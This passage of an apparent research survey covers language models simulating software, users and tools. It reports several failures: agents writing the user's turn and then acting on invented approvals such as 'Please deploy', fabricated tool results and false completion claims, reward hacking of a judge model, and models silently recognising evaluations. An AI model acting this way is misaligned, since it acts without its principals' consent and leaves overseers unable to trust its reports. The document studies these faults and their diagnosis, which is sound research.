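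The ratio was lower for agents that behaved unlike GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini's was 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. As with the deletion calls, a model that learns from competent users can predict success too often. In a smaller SciWorld experiment with 4,000 attempts, replacing GPT-4o's records with a mixture from four agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. GPT-4o-mini completed only about 13% of the real tasks, so its ratio depends on few successes, but the increase fits this explanation.

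The consistency ratio can also overstate a simulator's accuracy, because it compares two overall success rates and the agent may have succeeded at different tasks in each. Some ratios are above 1, including one of 1.20 for GPT-4-turbo in SciWorld with the trained Llama model, even though a simulation can't be more accurate than the game it simulates.

### One model for seven kinds of software

Text games have small vocabularies and fixed rules. Zuo and colleagues trained the Qwen-AgentWorld models on software that people use: terminals, coding tools, web search, websites, Android phones, desktop computers, and tools that agents use through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to other programs. The models read and write screens as text lists of buttons, menus and other elements.

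The data came from more than 10 million recorded interactions. The training text puts the agent's actions in user turns and the software's responses in assistant turns, the reverse of the usual arrangement, so the loss covers the text that ordinary agent training masks. The researchers masked most of the responses that repeated the request, keeping 5% of the tokens in the clearest cases, because copying teaches a model little about the software.

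The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 7,000 examples with written reasoning, and after that used reinforcement learning. A judge model compared each prediction with the real response and supplied 90% of the reward, and exact checks by ordinary code supplied the rest. The model being trained learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to the software's output. The exact checks and stricter instructions to the judge reduced this. The researchers also tried rewarding output that a judge couldn't tell from the real response, but the model hardly improved with that reward.

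To test the models, they built AgentWorldBench, which has 2,170 recorded steps from agents at work on established benchmarks. GPT-5.2 scored each prediction against the real response for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The scoring rules separate three kinds of content:

- Results that the history determines, such as the contents of a file the agent wrote, have to match exactly.
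- Things that were on the machine beforehand, such as software versions, only have to be plausible.
- Values that arise at run time, such as timestamps and process numbers, only need the right format and range.

Under these rules, the PyTorch version that ChatGPT gave in 2022 would have passed whether the model recalled it or guessed it. The rules are reasonable for a simulator, which can't check what a remote machine contains, but a high score doesn't mean that the output is true.

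The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model, with 397 billion parameters, had the best overall score: 58.7 out of 100, or about 3.3 on the judge's scale of 1 to 5. GPT-5.4, with only a prompt, scored 58.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.8. Before its training as a world model, the larger Qwen model scored 54.7. The smaller one, with 35 billion parameters, rose from 47.7 to 56.4.

So training did more to bring a small model level with large ones than to push it past the best of them. The advantage from training was much smaller than Li and colleagues found. The prompted models here were newer, and the judge accepted differences in wording that exact matching counts as errors. Much of what training adds may be knowledge of one environment's conventions.

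Search was the hardest category, with a best score of 37.8, compared with about 70 for MCP tools and 68 for coding tools. To predict search results, a model needs the contents of a changing web, and the judge gave results that contradicted the reference answer no credit for factual accuracy.

Zuo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model, which had no earlier world-model training, on terminal sessions only. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its search score from 20.2 to 32.0. They see this as evidence of general knowledge about how environments respond. But the model can't have learned what is on the web from terminal sessions, and the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so it may partly have learned what this kind of judge rewards.

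### Where plain prompting fails

Every question in AgentWorldBench includes the true history, so a mistake in one prediction never affects the next. Long and colleagues also ran the replay test with a prompted model as the simulator, and compared the plain prompt with their own system, Trace2Env. The agent attempted 100 tasks in ALFWorld and 40 in SciWorld.

| Environment | Simulator | Success in the real environment (%) | Success in the simulation (%) | Success on replay (%) |
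|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Plain prompt | 93 | 97 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 93 | 88 | 85 |
| SciWorld | Plain prompt | 85 | 92.5 | 45 |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 85 | 87.5 | 60 |

When a model simulated ALFWorld from a plain prompt, the agent did better than in the real game, but almost none of that success was genuine. In one attempt, the agent tried to place a tissue box with the command "put". The real game doesn't accept that command and leaves the box in the agent's hands, but the model wrote that the agent had placed it. The model's later responses were consistent with this, and the agent finished the task in the simulation even though its command would have failed in the real game.

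The 3% figure probably understates the model's knowledge. Many household tasks involve putting an object somewhere, so a single wrong assumption about the accepted command could spoil most of the replays. The model had learned what happens when someone puts a box on a shelf, but not that this game requires the word "move". When it was uncertain, it predicted that the action would succeed.

Trace2Env supplies that missing knowledge without training the model. Before the simulation, a model reads records of past sessions (40 for ALFWorld) and compiles a reference file of available actions, facts to keep track of, rules that seem to hold, and real examples of responses. During the simulation, the model looks up relevant entries and proposes a response and any changes to the state of the world. Ordinary code checks the proposed changes before they take effect and stores them separately from the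 conversation. When the agent typed "put", this system correctly reported that nothing had happened, and the agent then found the right command.

Recorded examples seem to help more than rules. In tests on terminal sessions, adding recorded examples to a bare list of actions and state variables raised the one-step score by about 2.5 points, while adding only the rules didn't help.

On one-step tests in seven other environments, the full system beat the plain prompt by only 6 to 7 points on average, with either GPT-5.6 Sol or a DeepSeek model as the simulator. These results aren't directly comparable with the replay tests, which used different environments. But a modest difference in one-step scores can still accompany a very large difference over a whole task, because an agent's later actions depend on the simulator's earlier outputs.

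### Answering in place of a real service

A large application often consists of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another through APIs. To test an online store's checkout, a developer needs a stand-in for the payment service. The usual stand-ins replay or adapt recorded responses, so they fail when the test sends a kind of request that nobody recorded.

*MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model as the substitute. A small server passes each request to the model, which writes a status code and a JSON body. The server returns these to the calling program as if the payment service had sent them. The model's prompt can include the service's source code, the caller's code and a summary of past traffic. It also keeps up to 20 earlier exchanges, so an item the caller has reserved stays reserved.

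Zhang ran 110 test scenarios on the real services and on the simulation, covering 14 pairs of programs from three applications. By the looser standard, a simulated scenario passed if its status codes and the structure of its responses were right. By the stricter one, the values also had to be ones that the real service could have returned. Ordinary code settled most of the comparisons, and two models from outside the one being tested judged most of the rest. The results depended heavily on what Claude Sonnet, the main model in the study, could see:

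| Information in the prompt | Right structure (%) | Right structure and values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Service's source code, caller's code and traffic summary | 98 | 92 |
| Service's source code only | 97 | 75 |
| Caller's code, traffic summary and example responses | 77 | 40 |
| Caller's code and traffic summary | 33 | 18 |

Averaged over the 14 pairs and three runs, the version with all the information got the values right in 93% of scenarios, compared with 7% for the best method based on recordings. One payment service, for example, declines charges above $100. For a charge of $100.01, the recording-based methods returned an approval because the recordings contained no refusals. The model declined the charge based on the limit in the source code.

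Without the source code, Claude Sonnet did well only where the caller's code revealed the answer. It got every scenario right for one shopping-cart service but only 9% of those for a service that manages user accounts, because the accounts were in a database it couldn't see. Two stronger models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, together fixed only 11 of the 90 scenarios that Sonnet had failed without the source code. When Zhang gave Sonnet one example response for each type of request, with the changing values removed, it produced the right structure in 56 of the other 79.

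Favorable conditions explain some of the 93%. The services were small, and the prompt held at most 8,000 characters of their source code. Zhang deliberately wrote scenarios that the recorded traffic didn't cover, which disadvantaged recording-based methods. Memorization is a less likely explanation, because one of the three applications was unpublished and the model still got 87% of its scenarios right.

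The remaining errors were mostly small. In 20 of 330 runs with the source code, the structure was right but a value was wrong, such as an outdated expiry time or a currency conversion off by a fraction of a cent. A person would hardly notice, but a test that checks the exact amount would fail. Each response also took 1.5 to 3 seconds, whereas a recorded response takes less than a millisecond.

### Simulated responses as training data

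Zhang could compare each simulated service with a real one, but Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues at Apple (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, simulated APIs that had never existed. They wanted to train agents on many kinds of software without building it. One model designed 1,062 API functions for 65 imaginary applications. Another, GLM-5.1, wrote both the agent's turns and the APIs' outputs.

In one example, a user asks the agent to remove every item over $20 from a food-delivery cart. No cart exists, so the simulator makes one up when the agent first asks to see it. It lists five kinds of food, two of which cost more than $20, and gives a total of $126.00 with tax and a delivery fee. As the agent removes the two expensive items, the simulator reports totals of $94.54 and then $67.96. Both are correct to the cent at the 8.5% tax rate implied by the first response. The simulator could invent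 any cart at first, but after that the cart and the agent's actions determined the totals.

Lee and colleagues check each response before the agent receives it. Ordinary code first checks the call for missing or malformed arguments and returns an error if it finds any. If the call is valid, the model writes a response, and code checks it against the API's specification. The same model then checks the response for contradictions with earlier ones. A response that fails either check goes back to the model with a list of the errors, and the session ends if the model runs out of attempts.

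A different model then judges each finished session three times, and the session enters the training data only if most verdicts are favorable. People who reviewed 200 of these decisions agreed with 95% of them. The final dataset has about 13,500 sessions.

To measure the simulator's quality, the researchers took 1,000 successful sessions and had another model judge all 26,716 simulated responses. It judged 96.0% of them valid. In 469 cases where a response depended on an earlier change, such as a deletion, the figure was 88.7%. These percentages measure agreement with the specification and the history, since there was no real API to compare with. The 4% judged invalid amounts to about 1,070 responses, or roughly one per session, even after all the checks.

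The data were still useful for training. AppWorld tests agents in simulated everyday applications that run on real code, none of which appeared in the training data. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters completed 25.2% of its standard tasks before training and 74.5% afterwards. When the researchers used a simulator that had no access to earlier calls, the same model reached 58.7%. An agent can evidently learn a good deal from responses that contradict one another, perhaps because they still show how to read a specification and form a call. But every model the researchers trained did better after training on consistent responses, both on AppWorld and on a second benchmark of office tasks.

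### Simulated users and tools in a safety audit

Anthropic uses the same ability to test its models before release. In its automated behavioral audit, a model plays the users and, in some scenarios, the tools. The tested model can then appear to delete a database or send an email without affecting anything real, and the auditors can see what it would have done.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behavior overall than Claude Opus 5 and less than Claude Mythos 5. It was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

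An audit needs less from a simulated tool than a software test does. An invented inbox can work as well as a real one if the tested model treats it as real. If the messages contradict one another, the model may recognize the test and behave differently. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.1 and found signs that the model, like earlier ones, sometimes recognized an evaluation without mentioning it. Implausible tool output is one of several things that could reveal a test.

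Simulated people raise a further problem when a test measures how people react. Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards run influence campaigns aimed at simulated people, and the model scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the test no longer distinguished strong models from stronger ones and partly because the targets weren't human.

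## When an assistant goes on to write the user's turn

Deployed assistants sometimes write a user message without being asked, then treat this invented user turn as if the user had sent it. The fault also has a spoken form, which is older and easier to diagnose.

### The user's voice in GPT-4o

GPT-4o takes in and produces speech with a single network, so the user's voice is part of what the model continues. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes rare cases during testing in which the model started to speak in a voice like the user's. In one recording, the model exclaims "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice like the tester's. The model must have generated this speech itself, because a harness that mixed up its labels could have attributed a recording to the wrong party but couldn't have produced new speech in the tester's voice.

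OpenAI trained the model on replies in a few preset voices created with actors. It also added a classifier that checks the audio as the model produces it and blocks the output if the voice isn't the chosen one. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, including clips in which the model had taken its voice from the prompt. About 4% of its alarms were false in English, and 5% in other languages. OpenAI still listed unintended imitation as a weakness of the model and relied on the classifier to end the conversation when the model used the wrong voice.

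A harness can detect that the model has started writing the user's turn by looking for a tag or a label such as "Human:". If the model leaves these out, only the style and content of the text show the change, since text has no voice to compare.

### Reports from Claude Code

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two incidents from late January in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had broad freedom to act without asking. In the first, Dwyer asked for a preview of a draft article and a list of its five worst errors. Claude Code found five, then wrote that they were all intentional, added "Please deploy", and published the article with the errors in it. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then corrected the errors and published the article again.

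In the second incident, the agent couldn't complete a search for cheap flights and asked whether to try the missing routes again. It then wrote Dwyer's reply itself, saying that this was enough, thanking the agent for solving a captcha, and promising to check the other routes by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, so these incidents involved an earlier model.

The best-known reports came in April. Edward James Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research, started the thread *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* after he and another user left Claude Code running in a loop to monitor training runs. Between checks, it sometimes wrote messages that began with "Human:" and then acted on them, including instructions to change how it monitored the runs. They saw this with Opus 4.6 and with Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on April 16.

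A commenter added a case from late March, with Opus 4.6. Claude Code had asked whether to commit its work (save it to the project's version history) and whether to update its file of standing instructions. After a notice appeared that a background agent had finished an experiment, Claude Code answered its own questions. It wrote "Yes, please commit" and approved the update, specifying a new default for later experiments. It had read one file when the user interrupted to say they hadn't typed that. Claude Code accepted this and replied that it had made no changes.

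Dwyer (2026) collected similar cases from other people in *Claude mixes up who said what*. One user, nathell, saw the agent ask "Shall I commit this progress?" and then approve its own request after several background commands had finished. Another user reported on Reddit that Claude had written an instruction to tear down an H100, an expensive graphics processor, and then attributed it to them.

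These cases don't show how often assistants write the user's turn, because they include only those that people noticed and chose to post. Dwyer suspects that most go unnoticed unless the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. If the agent invents a "yes" that the user would have given anyway, there is no visible harm.

### Whether the harness wrote the words

Dwyer at first blamed the harness, thinking it was labeling the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user. That would explain why the model was so confident that the user had spoken. Harnesses do make similar mistakes. In April 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, reported in *Cursor automatically injects "Your previous response was interrupted" after every response* that the editor kept adding a false user message after complete replies. The message was identical every time, as expected from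 a fixed string in a program.

The Claude Code messages, by contrast, answer the question the agent has just asked and mention details such as the captcha. They also read like something a user would type, unlike most reasoning. A model almost certainly wrote them, even if a harness then put them in the wrong place.

In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a report from May, a Cursor user describes a session with Opus 4.7 in which the agent offered several lettered options. A message then appeared that said "I choose B" in Chinese. The user hadn't sent it, but it had the "Human:" label, the date and time, and the tags that Cursor puts around a user's request. Cursor's staff confirmed that the editor was adding false requests to continue, and that the model was copying structural tags from its prompt into its output, where they could pass for a real message. Together,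 the two faults created a loop that used up much of the user's quota. The staff later said that recent versions had made the false requests much less common, but that they were still tracking the invented messages.

Opus 4.7 did much the same thing in another company's harness, so a labeling error in Claude Code is a poor explanation for the whole pattern. Dwyer also came to doubt that explanation after readers reported similar behavior in other interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. In *Bug Loop with Gemini Model*, users of Google's Gemini describe a model that kept replying to its own messages with no new input, and Google passed the reports to its engineers. It's unclear from the thread whether Gemini wrote any text as the user.

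### An unanswered question in the string

A harness can contribute to this even when it labels every entry correctly by its own rules. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) examined 88 Claude Code threads with 17,305 entries in the user role. Of these entries, 86.7% contained nothing that a person had plausibly typed, only tool results or text that Claude Code had inserted.

The late-March case shows how that could matter. The assistant asked whether to commit and ended its turn, and the harness waited for a person. Before anyone answered, a background agent finished, so the harness added a notice to the string and opened a new assistant turn. The string now contained an unanswered question, and the model had to write something. In most conversations an answer, usually yes, would have come by this point. The assistant should have waited, or commented on the finished experiment while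 leaving the commit question open. Instead, the model wrote the missing answer itself.

If this is what happened, the invented replies should resemble the replies users usually give. Suppose four in five people say yes when an agent offers to commit its work. A model that samples the user's answer will then approve about four times in five, whatever this particular user wants. The likely answer can also be something other than permission, as in the flight case, where someone who has already waited through a long search may well say that the results are good enough.

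One commenter on *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* worried that a model could learn to invent permission for things it would otherwise avoid, such as skipping a failing test, and so remove the conflict between obeying the user and gaming the task. The known cases are too few and too selectively reported to test this. A test would need to compare invented replies with real users' replies at the same points, to see whether the invented ones excuse the agent from work more often.

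### Missed stops and long sessions

The model could also fail to produce its end-of-turn token after the question and write the user's reply in the same output. This can't explain the late-March case, because the interface showed that the turn had ended and a notice had arrived before the invented yes. It could explain Dwyer's typo case, where Dwyer mentions no notice between the list of errors and the order to deploy.

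The "Human:" label, familiar from Anthropic's older interface, has more than one possible explanation. A current model that runs past its stopping point might write the label as ordinary text, and software that looks only for the modern control tokens would let it through. But a monitoring loop also gives the model a new assistant turn at every check, so the label could equally appear at the start of a correctly opened turn. Another commenter in the thread suggested that the tags themselves had failed, leaving the model to continue as if it were inside the user's turn, but couldn't say how they had failed.

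Some of Dwyer's readers noticed that the fault seemed to appear as a conversation approached the limit of the context window, the maximum length of text the model can take in. This is plausible, since the model has more speakers and old requests to keep apart. But a long session also contains more turns, so a rare error has more chances to occur even if its rate per turn stays the same. None of the reports give the rate per turn at different lengths, which would help distinguish these explanations.

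These explanations predict different things about the raw string, with its control tokens included:

| Explanation | Where the invented message sits | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness mislabels text | Under a user tag that the harness added | Correcting the labels |
| The model misses its end-of-turn token | In the same output as the assistant's question | Forcing a stop where the turn should end |
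| Long contexts confuse the model | Anywhere, but at a higher rate per turn late in a session | Shortening the history |
| The model continues with a likely reply | Often at the start of a new assistant turn, after a notice | Stating that nobody has replied |

Several of these explanations could be true together. For example, a long history might make the model worse at recognizing that a notice isn't a reply. The most informative experiment would be to run the model a few hundred times on the exact string from a real incident, then repeat this with the notice removed, with the same notice under a different role, and with the early part of the session cut. Most of the public evidence is screenshots and excerpts, which don't show the control tokens.

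Ordinary pretraining is enough to teach a model to write users' messages. A commenter in the thread took the invented messages as a sign that Anthropic had trained Claude to predict users and had been careless with its data, but they don't show either.

### Why the assistant acts on its own message

The agent makes two errors: it writes "Please deploy", and it treats the words as the user's. One reason for the second error is that the network tends to take its own actions as evidence. Style may be another. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models recognize a speaker more by the style of the text than by its role tag, so a model may treat an approval phrased like a user's as the user's own, even in the assistant's turn.

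Some models may lack a reliable internal marker of which messages are theirs. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) looked for such a marker in 25 models and classed twelve as having none. That would make it less surprising when a model writes the user's turn and then tells the user "that was your message". When someone asks who wrote a line, the model has only the text to go on, so its answer is poor evidence either way.

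### Anthropic's response

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces that spring's complaints about declining quality to three changes: a lower default level of reasoning, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. It doesn't mention invented user messages.

The deleted reasoning can't be the general cause. That fault ran from March 26 to April 10 and affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, but Dwyer's first cases came two months earlier, and Opus 4.7 came out after the fix. The fault might have contributed to the late-March report, which falls within or close to that period, since a model that has lost track of why it did something could also lose track of who asked for it.

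The closest Anthropic has come to an official explanation is one line in its release notes for Claude Code 2.1.205. Notices about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, to keep the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". Anthropic thus acknowledges that such approvals occur. The fix best fits the unanswered-question explanation, because the notice now includes the fact that the string used to leave out. But Anthropic gives no measurements, and it promises only that the agent won't act on invented approvals, not that the model will stop writing them. Another release fixed a simpler harness fault, in which Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks as keyboard input and let them approve pending actions.

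Anthropic also gave developers a way to keep such notices out of the user's turn. Its API began to accept system messages in the middle of a task, according to *Claude Opus 4.8*, ActuIA's article on that model's launch. Newer builds of Claude Code use these messages, as Syraxius, in *[Bugfix][Anthropic] Normalize Claude Code system messages* discovered when other software rejected the unfamiliar role. Neither source connects the change with invented approvals, but it should still help, because a notice in a system message looks less like the reply the assistant was waiting for. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs.

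### Text that the user never supplied

In July 2026, users found that a request referring to missing text could lead Claude Opus 5 to write that text. The results posted in the thread *Opus 5 Glitch Text* were often whole transcripts with both a user's and an assistant's messages. Others were stories or weak mathematical proofs. When the person who started the thread asked the model where the text had come from, it consistently answered that the text had been in their prompt.

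In one 28-turn transcript, an imagined user, typing in lower case, asks whether to confront a brother about their childhood, reveals more as the conversation goes on, and finally says that it's 2 a.m. and time for bed. This user, including the decision to leave, is more convincing than what most chat-tuned models produce when researchers tell them to play a user.

Users had mixed success reproducing the behavior. One commenter got it in about 70% of attempts, while another failed more than 30 times on Claude's website and succeeded only through the API. Small differences in wording mattered. One person compared accounts on the same subscription tier and concluded that some couldn't produce it at all, perhaps because of how Anthropic routed their requests. Another said it had stopped working for them and assumed it had been fixed. Users also saw it in Opus 4.8 and Fable.

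This can happen without any stop failing, because the model is in its own turn, where it is supposed to write. The string introduces text that is missing. In ordinary documents, such text nearly always follows its introduction, so the model predicts well by supplying it, even though the result is a bad reply. The late-March approval may have started in a similar way, except that an answer was missing rather than a document. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), whose author sells a handbook on such failures, cites a user report that when some results in a batch of tool calls came back empty, the model invented a user instruction as well as the output.

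The person who started the thread first suspected that Claude was showing them other people's prompts, then concluded that it was acting like a base model and completing what looked like an unfinished prompt. The style of the text favors the second view, because the supposed users wrote "genuinely", "honest" and dashes unusually often, as Claude does. Someone else disagreed and found that their samples sounded much more human than the assistant. A mixture of Claude's style and human style would account for both impressions. It would also match the experiments in which chat training narrowed a model's imitation of users without eliminating it.

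Commenters also disagreed about why many of the samples dealt with mental illness or flattery by chatbots. One inferred that the model was reproducing material from its safety training. The person who started the thread replied that people were more likely to post such samples than recipes. The commenter then conceded that their own wording might have skewed their results.

Research on other models' internal activity suggests a way to investigate this. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal features when it wrote as the assistant, as an assigned persona and as a character in a story. Personas kept a core of features associated with the assistant, but story characters did not. Both differed from the ordinary assistant in using what the paper calls an immersive simulation mode. The assistant sometimes entered this mode, or slowly drifted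 into it, in its default setting. If Opus 5 has comparable features, Anthropic could check whether the invented users keep the assistant's core, as the shared vocabulary suggests, or lack it, as story characters do.

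## When an assistant invents a tool's result

A fabricated tool result is text that an assistant presents as a tool's output although no tool produced it. In the Oslo exchange, the model could write the weather service's JSON itself, or skip the JSON and tell the user that it's 6 °C. Either way, the temperature looks like a real reading because the model draws it from the range that weather services report. Users can recognize an invented user message because they know they didn't send it, but they often don't notice an invented result because they asked for information they didn't already have.

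An assistant may invent a tool's result because the model is simulating the tool. Training that rewards confident answers could also cause this, as could a harness that fails to stop the model or loses the tool's output.

### The stop at "Observation:"

The fault is easiest to see in agents that use ReAct, a format that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and calling tools, all in ordinary text. A typical prompt in the documentation for LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lists the tools and then a fixed sequence of labeled lines: a thought, an action (the name of a tool), an action input, and an observation, which is "the result of the action". The sequence can repeat any number of times before the final answer.

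When asked for the weather in Oslo, the model writes a thought about needing current data, then "Action: get_weather" and "Action Input: Oslo, Norway". The harness should then run the tool and write the result on the next line. But nothing in the prompt indicates that the observations come from outside the model. The prompt presents the whole sequence as the format to use, so a model that follows it exactly will go on to write "Observation:" and a temperature, then a thought that it now knows the answer, and then the answer, all in a single output and without any tool having run.

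LangChain's standard guard is a stop sequence: a line break followed by the word "Observation". When the model produces that text, the software stops it, and the harness runs the tool and adds the real result. According to the documentation, the purpose is to prevent hallucinations. The guard is on by default, but developers can turn it off for models that don't support stop sequences. LangChain now describes this kind of agent as an older implementation that isn't well suited to production.

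A stop sequence halts generation only when the model writes that exact text. If the model goes from its action input straight to "Final Answer: It's 6 °C in Oslo", it never writes "Observation", so the stop sequence doesn't trigger. The harness then has to detect that the same output contains an action it hasn't run.

### Thirteen models without the stop

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 models in a harness that didn't detect invented tool results. The models used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools in a ReAct loop with no stop sequence. Whenever an output contained a final answer, the harness accepted it and ended the run, even if an earlier action in that output hadn't been executed.

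Gurram counts a run as fabricated if the agent received no tool output and its final answer still asserts an action or result that depends on a tool. Refusals, empty answers, bare placeholders and statements of intent don't count. The rates come from an experiment on a different question, in which the harness replaced an argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. If the agent makes no call, no argument is replaced, so the wrong arguments can't explain what it invents.

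The table shows ten of the models. Each attempted 200 tasks, except GPT-4o, which attempted 50.

| Model | Fabricated runs (%) | Runs without a tool call | Fabricated among those, according to a judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5 | 126 | 97 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 38.5 | 190 | 131 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18.0 | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.0 | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.5 | 120 | 29 |
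| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0 | 30 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.5 | 28 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 1 | 0 |

The percentages are minimums because they come from a fixed rule that rarely flags a run wrongly but misses about a third of the cases that the judge model flags.

The harness causes much of the fabrication. In 462 of the nine proprietary models' 469 runs without a tool call, the model had written an action and a final answer in the same output. Across all 13 models, those that made the fewest tool calls fabricated results most often. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of its runs in this setup and in 93.5% with native function calling, where the harness stops the model after it emits a structured call. The share of runs in which it could have invented a result without a tool call therefore fell from 39% to 6.5%, though these figures don't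 measure how often it did so.

Models differ in what they write after skipping the tool. According to the judge, GPT-4.1-mini invented a result in 28 of the 30 runs where it skipped the tool, while GPT-4o-mini did so in only 29 of 120. Both had the same prompt and parser, so the difference must come from the models, not the harness.

An ordinary benchmark can miss fabrication on this scale. In runs without the wrong arguments, Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool on 94% of the tasks that Gurram could verify. Simple text matching rated 63.4% of its answers correct because they mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram checked the calls and the reported values against the tools' data, 5.6% were correct.

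The simulated tools are unlikely to be the cause. In a separate trial, four OpenAI models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of tasks with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference small enough to be chance. However, none of the 13 models is current, and a better harness would lower the rates.

### Requests with something missing

Anthropic tested for the same behavior without giving the model any suitable tool. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asked for work that needed an unavailable tool, such as running code, reading a file or querying a database. The other referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled placeholders.

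Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 84.8% of the missing-tool prompts and 93.8% of the missing-context prompts. On the missing-tool prompts, Opus 4.5 did so 35.1% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 26.0% of the time. The earlier models often wrote a tool call followed by a block of results, as though a shell or a database had returned them. Mythos Preview usually explained that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

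Anthropic selected the prompts against Opus 4.6, so that model's score is probably lower than it would be on ordinary requests. Opus 4.5 also failed on nearly two thirds of the missing-tool prompts, but the two models are closely related and may share many weaknesses, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Mythos Preview still failed on 76 of the 500 prompts.

These failures fit well with the view that the model is simulating a transcript. In transcripts where a user asks for a database query, the query and its output usually follow, so a model that continues the typical transcript writes both. A harness that offers no tools is also unlikely to check for calls, so the model can go straight from an invented call to its invented result. A lost result is an unlikely cause, because there was no tool to return one.

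Anthropic tested the later Claude Mythos 5.1 for input hallucination, which it defines as inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. In about 4,100 sessions of the company's automated audit, scored by a judge model, Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than its predecessors. Many of the scenarios don't involve missing inputs, so the average score is useful for comparing models but doesn't show how often the fault occurs.

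While monitoring its own use, Anthropic found a rare case in Fable 5.1, which shares Mythos 5.1's weights. The model had to count consecutive alerts that got no human response. It reset the counter after claiming that a user, whose name it had made up, had written "well done Claude!"

### Cancelled calls in Claude Code

In late May 2026, Claude Code users began reporting that Claude Opus 4.8 invented tool results, even though Claude Code has real tools and a modern interface for calling them. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* summarizes several reports from the product's public issue tracker on GitHub. Claude Code can run several tool calls from one assistant turn at once. If one fails, it cancels the others, and their results come back empty or as a cancellation notice. Opus 4.8 then sometimes made up plausible output, such as a command result or a check mark with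 "done".

When a tool call is cancelled, the string contains the call but no result. Transcripts almost always have a result at that point, and the model writes one. An unanswered question leaves a similar gap, which may explain some invented user turns. The proper response to a cancelled call is to report the cancellation or repeat the call.

Models have also been reported to invent results when no cancellation was involved. Yurukusa (2026), in *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week*, describes a flight search in which the model gave a price of $891 per person before the search had returned. The actual price was about $645. Some users got the model to promise not to do this again, but it broke the promise in the next turn. On June 10, a user inspected a session's raw log and found no call matching a tool run the model had described. On June 12, another user reported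 that the model had claimed to have published a release and edited files, although the logs again showed no tool run.

If those logs are complete, the model never requested a result, so the harness had none to lose. The cancellation wasn't new with Opus 4.8 either, since Claude Code had already cancelled parallel calls in this way with Opus 4.5. In two accounts, the fabrications became rare or stopped after a switch back to Opus 4.7, which is weak evidence that the model changed. Both accounts come from the same writer, who admits to having no controlled test of the switch, and neither gives rates for either model.

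An article in TechNewsWorld describes a clearer case of imitation. When the developers of an agent compressed its long history, they included markers showing that a tool had carried out each past action. They expected the markers to reinforce the rule that every action needs a tool. After many compressed turns, the model began to write the markers itself, as plain text, without calling a tool. Those false entries then went into the compressed history, where nothing distinguished them from real ones.

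Here the harness supplied the pattern and the model continued it. The change appeared as the markers accumulated in the conversation, so it probably didn't come from a habit the model learned in training. This is one article about one system, but developers could easily reproduce the effect by varying the number of markers in the history.

### When the tool returns nothing usable

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, ran a controlled test of what a model does when a tool's response lacks the requested value. They required Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool, then gave it such a response. The requests concerned fictional systems, such as ones for banking, flights and medical records, so the model couldn't know the answers from training. Calling the tool again always produced the same response.

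A judge model classified each answer, counting it as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning or declined with a false excuse, such as a policy against reading account balances. The main results cover the 688 requests that the tool could handle according to its description, 86 for each kind of failure.

| What the tool returned | Status in the response | Dishonest answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
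| A redaction mark in place of the value | ok | 45.3 |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3 |
| Outdated or expired data | ok | 18.6 |
| Data without the necessary field | ok | 14.0 |
| No data | ok | 8.1 |
| Data that broke off before the value | ok | 3.5 |
| A server error | error | 0.0 |
| A timeout | error | 0.0 |

Overall, 14.1% of answers were dishonest, and all of them followed a tool response with the status "ok". This fits the view that the model writes the most likely continuation of the string, since an assistant usually reports the error after an error message and a value after "ok".

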